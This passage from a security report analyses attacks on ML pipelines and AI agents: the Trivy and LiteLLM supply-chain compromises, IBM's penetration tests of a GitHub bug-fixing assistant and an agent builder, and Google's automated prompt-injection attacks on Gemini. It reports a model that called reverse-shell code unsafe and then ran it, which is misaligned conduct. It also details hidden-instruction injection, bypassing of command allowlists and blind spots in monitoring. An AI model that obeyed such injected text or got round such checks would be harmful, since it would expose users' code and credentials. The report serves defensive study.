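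Hawkins provides searches of each service's logs to detect these attacks. The search for model theft from SageMaker reports any account that, from one network address and within 24 hours, lists the models, looks up the details of one, checks the storage settings and downloads files. The search for a replaced model also requires an upload. A data scientist could do all of this as part of normal work, so whoever reviews the results has to know which accounts normally update models. An attacker who spread the steps over two days would not match the search. MLflow's logs are useful only if it is launched with extra options, and one of the MLflow searches looks for the name of X-Force's own tool, MLOKit, a name that a real attacker could change.

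Hawkins recommends hardening the systems by treating data scientists like database administrators, with separate accounts for training systems, extra monitoring of their computers and a second factor at login. Access tokens should have expiry dates, notebooks should contain no passwords, and only known network addresses should be able to reach the model storage. The company should check model files for tampering before deployment.

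An expiry date might have made the token on the file share useless. A second factor helps less against the device code phishing in the last scenario, because the attacker starts a login, persuades the victim to approve it on Microsoft's genuine page, second factor included, and then receives the token.

Hawkins doesn't say how many clients the team attacked this way or how often the attacks failed, so the scenarios show what an intruder with a stolen credential can do, but not how many companies are exposed to such an attack.

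### How common dependency problems are

X-Force's attackers had to find a credential first. An attacker who controls a package that the pipeline installs can skip that step, because the package runs in an environment that holds the pipeline's credentials.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the security problems that developers of AI projects report. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models. A small language model trained on examples they had labelled helped them identify 312,868 discussions about security. They analysed a sample of 753 by hand, and 24% involved a security problem with a dependency, a package that the project relies on. The most common problem was an old package with a known flaw. Other developers asked whether a source was trustworthy or reported a package that contained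 malware.

The 24% describes only the sample, not all 312,868 discussions. The researchers drew roughly half the sample from each site, although GitHub supplied 97% of the discussions. They also defined security broadly. The most common type of problem, at 35%, was software that crashed or failed because files, frameworks or packages didn't fit together.

Developers usually upgraded, removed or replaced vulnerable packages. Upgrading is the right response to an old flaw, but it can also install a malicious new release. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO models. Attackers used a flaw to publish versions of its package that secretly mined cryptocurrency, and users worked out what had happened in public discussions on GitHub. As in the first marimo attack, CVE lists would give little warning. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions were linked to a CVE.

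### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that routes a company's requests to different AI model providers, so it often holds the company's keys to all of them. Trivy, maintained by the security company Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws. According to the usual account, in March 2026 attackers first compromised Trivy and through it obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Both projects' reports support this, though LiteLLM's maintainers describe the connection cautiously.

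The attack on Trivy began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in its GitHub automation and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security. Trivy's team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. According to Trivy's advisory, reproduced in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, the team also did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a valid token could have read the new credentials.

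On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It was available for about three hours, according to another copy of the advisory in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*. The attackers also changed two add-ons that projects use to run Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. Each version of an add-on has a tag, a name that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can point the tag at different code. The attackers pointed 76 of the 77 tags of one add-on, and all seven of the other, at malicious code, so even a project that had deliberately stayed on an older version could get the attackers' code on its next run. On 22 March, they published two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as Docker images.

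Two days later, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software installs packages. Version 1.82.8 soon followed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, and OSV lists the same two versions. Initial evidence suggested that the attackers had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The source code on GitHub contained nothing malicious, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

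The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* said version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran the code whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), an outside user first reported the release to PyPI.

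The claim that the two compromises are linked comes from LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the "present understanding" of the company's chief executive and chief technology officer that a compromised Trivy package ran during LiteLLM's security scan. The package could read the pipeline's environment variables, which included the publishing credentials. The *Security Update* says that the company believes Trivy was the origin, but elsewhere says only that the incident "may be linked" to it. Neither account gives the version of Trivy or the date of the scan. The explanation is still convincing, because the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, Trivy could access the credentials, and the dates fit.

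LiteLLM's reports don't support the larger numbers that circulated later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in March to 2,488 corporate domains. But SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed during a five-day collection run before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Five days before 24 March is 19 March, when the attackers changed Trivy, so most of these organisations were probably compromised through Trivy or another tool, not LiteLLM. Both figures also come from companies that sell security services.

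### Why a scanner is privileged software

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy to make its releases safer. Trivy needed to read only the software under test and a list of known flaws, but it also had access to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. At the time, every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a service that runs pipelines. LiteLLM stored the publishing credentials there as environment variables, which any step could read.

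Attackers seem to choose scanners for this reason. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, told ITPro that the group behind the attack had also targeted KICS, a scanner for configuration files, and that such tools usually run where valuable credentials are.

The same risk applies to Semgrep, TruffleHog and the model scanners a careful team would add to its pipeline, and to any program that attacks the model as a release check. Each is outside code that runs automatically, often with more access than it needs. A list of the shop's dependencies could easily leave them out, because the finished product doesn't contain them.

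### Defences against the March attack

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a tool or package that the pipeline installs. A version number or tag is not enough, because a tag can be moved to different code, as happened with Trivy. The pipeline should identify the code by its hash, which changes if anyone alters the code. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, which fixed the versions of its packages and was unaffected, while anyone who installed LiteLLM without a fixed version during the attack could have received the malicious one.

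Pinning needs a rule for when to move to a new version. LiteLLM planned a cooldown, a waiting period before it adopts a new release. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious Trivy release and both malicious LiteLLM versions. But a fixed wait also delays security fixes, and the first attack on marimo came less than ten hours after its advisory. The shop should let a person shorten the wait for an urgent security fix after checking that it is genuine.

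Pipelines need short-lived credentials as much as notebooks do. LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March were long-lived, and the company planned to switch to PyPI's Trusted Publisher system. Under that system, PyPI accepts uploads from one named pipeline and issues a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent password to steal from the environment. A malicious scanner running in the same job could still misuse the credential before it expired.

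For that reason, scanning and publishing should be separate jobs on separate machines. LiteLLM decided to split its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. In the shop's pipeline, the scanning job would get a copy of the code and no passwords, and the publishing job would run no outside tools. The separation works only if the scanning job can't change what the publishing job releases, because a compromised scanner that could edit the finished package could tamper with a release without the password.

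The last defence is to limit who can start a workflow and what it may do. A workflow is GitHub's term for an automated series of steps. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and a workflow that handles these proposals with the project's own credentials gives outsiders a way to reach those credentials. An agent that reads bug reports and can start workflows creates a similar opening. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Keras project whose workflows used tokens with permission to write to everything. An attacker who compromised one dependency could have taken over the repository and released malicious packages. A workflow that runs tests usually needs only to read the code, and a release should need approval from someone who didn't start it.

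### The October compromise

LiteLLM published its first release from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March. By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company used Trusted Publisher uploads and signed Docker images with immutable tags, and allowed only one account, tied to an office laptop, to publish. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM says, its own pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

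Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally put in a public repository in May. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and take the organisation owner's GitHub token. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which summarises Jensen and Wang's analysis, reports that the attacker then used the owner's access to every repository to run workflows that copied out secrets, including the tokens of two more engineers.

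At the start of the week of 21 October, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the laptop rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker now held three engineers' tokens. Help Net Security reports that they used the first to change the pipeline and start the release, the second to approve it and the third to delete the workflow records. The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen.

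The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. One organisation's automated systems can download a package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

| Defence | March attack | October attack |
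|---|---|---|
| Tools pinned by hash | Would probably have kept the malicious Trivy out | No help, because the attacker entered through GitHub accounts |
| Separate scanning and publishing jobs | Would have kept the publishing credentials from the scanner | No help, because the attacker could rewrite the pipeline |
| Short-lived credentials | Would have left no lasting publishing password to steal | Would have helped if the master key from May had expired |
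| Approval by a second person | No help, because the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | Failed, because the attacker held several engineers' tokens |
| Signed releases | Could have revealed the direct upload, if users checked | Failed, because the pipeline signed the malicious version |
| One-day wait before users upgrade | Would have protected them | Would have protected them |

The March defences would probably have stopped the March attack, but most of them work only if the attacker doesn't control the accounts that manage the pipeline. The laptop rule was meant for that case, since a stolen token alone would not have satisfied it. If the company had kept the rule, the attacker might still have used the owner's access to get around it, but would have needed at least one more step.

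### Testing a pipeline

LiteLLM added zizmor, a static analyzer that checks the files defining a pipeline for unpinned tools and leaked credentials. It would probably have flagged the kind of mistakes LiteLLM made in March, but it can't tell whether a GitHub token has been compromised. It is also another scanner in the pipeline, so it should run without access to credentials.

A dynamic test can measure how much access each step has. The tester temporarily replaces the scanner with a harmless script that lists the names, but not the values, of the credentials it can read. For a scanning job, the list should be empty. In LiteLLM's pipeline before the March attack, it would have included the publishing credentials for PyPI and two container registries.

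The tester should also try to start a release from both an outsider's account and an ordinary developer's account, and both attempts should fail. A red team can go further and start with an engineer's token, as X-Force's exercises start with a data scientist's login. Testing LiteLLM's pipeline this way in the week of the October attack could have shown that two stolen tokens were enough to publish a release.

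In both compromises, a credential also stayed valid after the team had discovered a leak. Trivy's team missed some of its credentials in March, and LiteLLM's team removed a file in May without revoking the master key in it. After any leak, someone should try each old credential to confirm that the service refuses it.

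## Agents: IBM Research's penetration tests of two products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research ran in 2025. One targeted an AI assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers hid instructions in a bug report, which let them run code on the server behind the assistant. The other targeted a platform on which users build their own agents.

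Both products were proprietary, whereas most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. Companies with coding standards and formal security reviews might be expected to build safer agents. The paper doesn't name the products or the companies behind them.

### The GitHub assistant

GitHub users report bugs in issues, which are a project's discussion threads. A developer who had installed the assistant could add a special tag to an issue to have it analysed. The assistant then sent the issue, all its comments and a copy of the project's code to one or more agents. Each agent looked for the faulty code and described a fix, such as adding a missing check at a certain line. A majority vote or a judge model picked one answer, and the assistant posted it as a comment.

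If the developer had switched on editing and used the editing tag, additional agents turned the suggestion into code. A judge model chose the best version, and the assistant posted it as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject.

The agents could read files and use a terminal that ran only approved commands. The application ran in the company's production cloud, and the language models ran on separate, isolated machines.

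The testers considered two kinds of attacker, contributors and owners. A contributor can read a project's code and open issues but can't change the code or tag issues. Anyone with a GitHub account can be a contributor to a public project. To attack, a contributor has to write an issue and wait for the owner to tag it in good faith. An owner can also change the code and tag issues. Anyone who installs the assistant on their own project is an owner, and might use it to attack the machines behind the assistant.

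Some of the attackers' goals involved projects they had no right to change. They might get the assistant to propose a fix that introduces a flaw, plant a weakness that harms only other software built on the project, or make the assistant reveal private code. Their other goals were to run code on the hosting machines and steal keys, passwords or the application's source from them.

The testers assumed an attacker who sees only the assistant's output, but they themselves had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They attacked an isolated copy to avoid disrupting the live service. Eykholt and colleagues argue that code access only sped up the work and that a determined attacker could learn much the same from outside. That is easy to believe for the misleading fixes, because the assistant's explanations appeared in public comments, but less obvious for the terminal flaw,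 which depended on details of the approved list.

### From a bug report to the host

The attack starts with text that the project's owner can't see. GitHub issues use Markdown, a simple formatting language, and GitHub hides some of the text when it displays the page. The testers put instructions inside a link with no visible words, so the owner saw an ordinary bug report with a little blank space. The assistant read the raw text, including the instructions.

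The assistant also relied too heavily on the bug report. It compared the reported error with the code instead of trying to reproduce the bug, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match. The real project did not change, but the proposed fix was then based on altered code.

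If the shop published the code of its refund service and used this assistant, a stranger could report, with an invented error trace, that refunds crash at the check on the customer's original card. The assistant might then propose a patch that removes the check.

The assistant gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so attackers could install it on a project of their own and adjust the hidden text until it worked before sending that text to a more valuable target. Automated attackers use feedback to improve in much the same way.

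An attacker could use the terminal to get from the assistant to its host. Two of the approved utilities, one for editing text and one for finding files, have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such feature but missed others. Hidden instructions could tell the assistant to use these to run the attacker's commands on the server. The testers used this method to open a reverse shell, a connection from the server to the attacker's machine through which the attacker types commands. An owner could run commands on the server more easily by putting a script in their own project and telling the assistant to run it.

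The container around the assistant did little to limit the damage because it could reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the projects that used the assistant. On the live service, one bug report could presumably have exposed other customers' private code.

### The agent builder

The second product was a feature added to the chat playground of a company's AI service. Users chose tools from a library, tried out an agent and published it to their workspace, where it answered at a public address with a random name.

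The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user of the platform. Such a user can always build a malicious agent, so the testers left that out of scope. They asked whether the platform gave its users more access than an agent should have, such as a way out of the agent's environment or into the company's systems.

Two tools ran code on the company's servers. A Python interpreter ran code the model wrote, and a tool builder ran code the user supplied. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the product as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But those safeguards would protect the user's finished agent, while the company's servers were already running the code during the trial.

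When the testers asked an agent for code that opens a reverse shell, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it. In 2026, an agent also wrote and ran a reverse shell for NVIDIA's red team. The team usually told agents that they were debugging or were administrators.

However, a more cautious model would not have protected the agent builder, because the tool builder had a debug screen where users could run their own code without going through a model.

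From the command line, the testers found a container with no limits on outgoing traffic and few on the system calls programs could make. It held security certificates, the addresses of internal services and details of the company's systems. Files also persisted from one container to the next, so one user might be able to read another's files. Eykholt and colleagues say an attacker could use such material to move further into the network, but they don't report doing so.

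### What a prompt test would have missed

A tester who sent prompts to the two products' models and read the replies could have found some of this.

| Finding | Prompt test of the model alone |
|---|---|
| The model obeys instructions hidden in an issue | Could find it, if the tester pastes in the raw text |
| The model believes a false error report over the code | Could find it, if the tester supplies both |
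| The owner can't see the hidden instructions | Would miss it, because it depends on how GitHub displays the page |
| Approved commands can start other programs | Would miss it, because the fault is in the list |
| The server can connect to any outside address | Would miss it |
| Other users' files or projects are within reach | Would miss it |
| The debug screen runs code without the model | Would miss it, because no model takes part |
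| The model warns about unsafe code and runs it anyway | Would show the warning and the code, but not the run |

The last row resembles GLM-5.2's results in the harness benchmark, where warnings often came in runs that the attacker still won. Eykholt and colleagues describe a single case and don't say how often the agent builder's model did this.

### Why approval failed

After the tests, the researchers asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

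The owner could not see the hidden text, so they had not agreed to it. The tag also came before the agent had chosen any action, so there was nothing specific to approve. An owner could reject a bad pull request, but by then any malicious command would already have run on the server.

Many coding agents ask the user to approve each command, but the evidence that this improves security is poor. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

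Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the study environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Still, the fall over a session fits the usual explanation that people stop reading requests when there are too many. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Approval seems to work better when it is rare and covers a decision a person can understand.

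### Why the command list failed

The GitHub assistant's developers had restricted its terminal to listed commands, checked those commands for banned options and blocked the symbols that redirect output into files. But they had based the list on commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, so it reflected usefulness more than safety. Powerful features of old developer tools caused security problems here, as they did for the coding agents at Pwn2Own.

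Another flaw in the checking was that the software compared text with fixed patterns and skipped the blocklist once a command matched the allowlist. An attacker could therefore run a forbidden command by attaching it to a permitted one.

Blocklists used alone do worse. For *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 blocklists from GitHub projects that use coding agents. A language model worked out what each list was meant to prevent and proposed other commands with the same effect, which the researchers ran in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block what they were meant to. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average. The study covered only file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting, and did not test network access.

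Chen and Lin found statistical support for two causes. The people who write the lists don't know the more obscure commands, and they deliberately leave out general-purpose ones because agents need them for ordinary work. The GitHub assistant's developers also faced the second problem, since a coding agent that can't edit text isn't much use. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) reports that a flaw in Claude Code's check on a text-editing utility let commands write to files they should not have touched.

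A longer list can't solve this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application sees a command only before it starts. If the command then launches another program, the application can't see or control that program.

### Why the monitoring failed

The GitHub assistant's developers also trusted the company's cloud infrastructure, which already hosted other applications and had logging and alarms. Most attacks on an ordinary application, which offers a fixed set of functions, come from outside addresses. The assistant, however, wrote and ran new commands in response to text from strangers, and those commands came from a trusted internal service. The monitoring raised no alarm about the testers' activity.

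Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. Trend Micro's advice to watch for AI software opening a command line would also have worked badly here, because the assistant opened one in normal use. A connection from its server to an unknown address would have been a better warning sign.

The products also did not always record what the agent was trying to do, which action it took and what the result was. Without that record, investigators may see that a command ran but not which issue prompted it.

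### The proposed fixes

| Failed safeguard | Proposed fix | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Rules that decide access by user, project and type of data, plus filters for hidden instructions | Rules that are hard to write and check |
| Command lists | A sandbox that the operating system enforces | Setup work and lost functions |
| Inherited monitoring | A log of the agent's steps, and limits on outgoing traffic | Delays, if the monitor must judge actions before they run |

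Under access rules of this kind, an issue in one project could never expose another customer's code, no matter who had tagged it. The filters are less dependable because they have to recognise an attack. One simple measure that avoids this need would be to give the assistant only the text that GitHub displays, so that it reads the same report as the owner.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They advise running it under an account with few rights, in a container without secrets or unneeded tools, and letting it connect only to approved addresses.

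In both tests, such a sandbox would have stopped the attack partway. The GitHub assistant would still have run the attacker's command, but the reverse shell could not have connected and the attacker could not have accessed the other projects' code. The agent builder would still have run users' Python code, as intended, but that code could not have reached anything of value. A sandbox would not have stopped the false error report, which used only the assistant's normal ability to read an issue and suggest a change. The main defence against that attack is still a developer who reviews the patch.

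NVIDIA's testers report that when a company limited outgoing traffic, they had to attack through the agent's chat, which was slower and less reliable. They could still often get the agent to reveal passwords in its replies, so secrets also have to be kept out of the sandbox.

NVIDIA says a sandbox must block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the agent's working folder, and any change to the agent's configuration files, even one the user approves. Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and NVIDIA says the delay this adds is often modest compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

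### What the fixes cost: OpenClaw

To see whether agents had improved since 2025, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A central program on the user's computer, the gateway, passes each message to a language model along with the chat history and a set of permitted tools, which can run commands, control a browser and edit files. The researchers chose OpenClaw because companies often copy or adapt open-source agents for their own products.

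OpenClaw's developers had added many defences. Users can list who may talk to the agent and which devices, plugins and tools it may use. Tools can run in containers, a malware service scans skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), and an audit checks the settings against rules. The project had also announced mathematical proofs for parts of its security, but the repository that held them has since disappeared.

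So many permissions are hard to manage. Rules can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and a complicated order of precedence determines which rule takes effect. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may loosen the rules or write ones that don't do what they intended. An audit can't catch an unintended rule, because the rule is valid and only the user knows what it was for.

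Reports from users suggest that access is the main difficulty. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and identified 521 instances of known types of weakness. Access control accounted for 35.3%, including gateways open to the internet and overly generous default settings. One user had connected the agent to two messaging apps and found it sending messages without permission. These are users' complaints and concerns, not confirmed flaws. Of the 543 pieces of advice other users gave in the comments, about 27% concerned giving the agent less access, 17% isolation and only 10% human approval.

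The sandbox also removes some of the product's appeal. In the version that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed, the user's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's rights. The agent could therefore update software or tidy files as the user would, but a hidden instruction in a web page could, in theory, make the agent rewrite its own settings and switch off its protections.

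GitHub's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw that came to light in May 2026. OpenClaw had a blocklist of settings that the agent was not supposed to change, but developers kept the list by hand and it fell behind as they added settings. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore save unsafe changes that survived a restart. The fix replaced the blocklist with a short allowlist.

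Sandboxing was still off by default in June. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page, it is "not a perfect security boundary", and the user has to build a container image before switching it on. The container has no network access, and the standard image lacks Node, which some skills need. Installing Node when the container starts requires network access, a writable system and administrator rights, and allowing these undoes much of the protection. The gateway and any tools the user has exempted stay outside the sandbox.

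Sandboxes also have faults. OpenClaw's web-browsing container started the browser with the browser's built-in sandbox switched off, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026). A tester should therefore try to reach a forbidden file and an outside address from within the sandbox, not just confirm that sandboxing is on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing can also save work. With the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, users set limits on files and network addresses once instead of approving each command, and the operating system applies those limits to every program a command starts. Eykholt and colleagues think few developers or users have the expertise to build a sandbox, so they want ready-made ones that developers can add with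 a simple call.

### Compared with NVIDIA's findings

Two tests can't show how common these flaws are. NVIDIA's red team has assessed dozens of AI applications, and in October 2025 NVIDIA published the three problems it considered most significant. The first was running model-written code without enough isolation, which both of IBM's tests also found. NVIDIA advises developers to have the model choose from a fixed set of safe functions, and to use a sandbox if the application must run new code.

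The second concerned applications that retrieve documents for the model to use in its answers. Some let users read documents they had no right to see, often because the application fetched everything with one account that had broad access. Others let outsiders add documents. For example, an assistant that searches a user's e-mail will also find messages sent by an attacker. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude external e-mail from the search. The GitHub assistant had similar faults, since strangers supplied the text it read and its server could reach other projects.

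The third involved links and images in the model's answers. An attacker can use an injection to make the model include an image whose web address contains part of the user's conversation. The user's browser then requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address. Allowing images only from approved sites prevents this. Eykholt and colleagues report nothing similar, although they used the same kind of formatting to hide their instructions in the model's input.

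| Problem | IBM: GitHub assistant | IBM: agent builder | NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code without enough isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak access control | Copies of other projects | Files left by other users | Document stores | Agents open to any colleague |
| No limits on outgoing traffic | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Secrets or internal details within reach | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
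| Links and images that leak data | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not listed |

The two teams' agreement on running code is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it doesn't show how often. Neither team says how many products it tested without finding the flaw, and both look for it because it gives an attacker so much. Eykholt and colleagues list only the attacks that worked and don't estimate what they missed. They had the GitHub assistant's code but don't say whether they had the agent builder's. They told the developers about the flaws promptly but don't report which ones were fixed.

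## Automated attackers against agents: Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas

An attacker could refine the hidden text for the GitHub assistant by trial and error, and a program can repeat that process thousands of times.

The shop could run such a program against a copy of its own support assistant, set up with invented orders and a refund tool that moves no money. Its engineers would choose a goal, such as a refund to an account the customer never mentioned. The program would then repeat four steps.

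1. A language model, the attacker, writes a support ticket with an instruction hidden in it.
2. The copy of the assistant does an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's tickets, and reads the hidden instruction along the way.
3. A checker searches the log for the forbidden refund and gives the ticket a score.
4. The attacker gets the score, and sometimes the assistant's whole log, and writes a better ticket.

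After enough rounds, the engineers test the best tickets on conversations not used in the search, because a ticket's success can depend on a quirk of one conversation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published accounts of running this loop against their own agents.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that Google runs against successive versions of its Gemini models. In the basic scenario, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email and wants Gemini to send them the passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email-sending function with the attacker's address and the right number. A reply that only contains the text of such a call doesn't count. Other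 scenarios replace the email with a calendar invitation, or the passport number with a social security number or a password reset token.

The attacker can't know the passport number in advance, so one text has to work on many people. For each scenario, the researchers therefore generated 2,000 invented conversations with different private data and kept some back for testing. A method's success rate is the share of 500 unseen conversations in which its best text worked.

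Three methods search for text that gets Gemini to make the harmful call. In Actor-Critic, one model writes a text, which is scored by the probability that Gemini assigns to making the call, and a second model then suggests improvements. Beam Search starts with a blunt request, adds random word fragments to the end, and keeps those that raise the same probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only Gemini's replies, and scores each one by how many characters would have to change to turn it into the harmful call.

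Scoring is the hardest part because the harmful call either happens or it doesn't, so before the first success the attacker has little sign of whether it is getting closer. Gemini often sent the email with "PLACEHOLDER" where the passport number belonged, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a text that caused this was worth developing. The probability score was also a poor guide to how often the call happened. A badly guided attacker makes an agent look safer than it is.

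The attacks worked well on Gemini 2.0 Flash with no added defences. In each of 12 scenarios, at least one method found an attack text that succeeded in over 70% of conversations. The researchers estimated that a highly successful text cost under $10 to find. They tested the model alone, without the guardrails that Google's products add.

They then added eight defences, one at a time, in the scenario with a calendar invitation and a passport number. They attacked each defence with texts built against the undefended model, and again with texts built while the defence was running. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods, in percent. Without any defence, it was 100%.

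| Defence | How it works | Texts built without the defence | Texts built against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Shows Gemini sample attacks and good responses | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells Gemini not to trust it | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning | Ends the prompt with an instruction not to reveal private data | 5.8 | 10.8 |
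| Perplexity filter | Flags statistically unusual text | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an attack has taken place | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has a separate model compare the response with the retrieved text | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | Has a separate model compare the response with the user's request | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Six of the eight defences did worse against the adaptive attacker. The other two, the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, seem to have done better only because the defended system gave the attacker's search misleading signals. A real attacker could use adaptive or non-adaptive text, so the higher attack success rate in each row is the safer estimate. By that measure, the retrieved-data classifier let through 68.2% of the attacks.

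The user-instruction classifier did best, probably because it sees only the user's request and Gemini's actions, not the attacker's text. But Shi and colleagues warn that the classifiers and the Warning defence probably fit this simple test too closely, since the attacker needed only one extra function call. The Warning defence would also hinder a user who actually wants to send a passport number to a hotel.

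The effectiveness of some defences also varied from one model to the next. Spotlighting kept all three methods' success rates at 3% or less on an early Gemini 1.5 Flash, in an email scenario. On Gemini 2.0, in the calendar scenario, TAP got past it 75% of the time with a text that wasn't built to defeat it. The retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 82% of harmless test emails on Gemini 1.5 Flash, possibly because the emails were spam and Google had trained the classifier to find unsafe content.

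### Training Gemini on the attacks

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist the attacks. The team used a fourth method, Linear Generation, to rewrite successful attack texts into thousands of variations. To get examples of good behaviour, it ran the attacks against Gemini with the Warning defence switched on and kept the responses in which the attack failed. The user-instruction classifier then removed any response that still followed the attacker. The team trained Gemini on the remaining examples and with further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

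The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the training also helped with a new tool. The table gives success rates in percent for attacks on passport numbers, with the training as the only defence.

| Scenario | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
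| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The training lowered attack success rates by 47 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from Beam Search, whose random word fragments nearly stopped working. Against TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, the training halved the success rate for email and barely changed it for calendar invitations. An attacker would pick TAP, so the average overstates the protection.

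Google also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Training and the Warning defence worked better together than either did alone. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against the trained model with the warning. The researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, though this had been a common objection to it. They also found that Gemini models had become much more capable since early 2024 without becoming similarly resistant, and that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

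Google used the same attack methods for training and testing, so the figures don't show how well Gemini 2.5 would resist other kinds of attack. They also date from May 2025 and don't cover later Gemini models.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate safety

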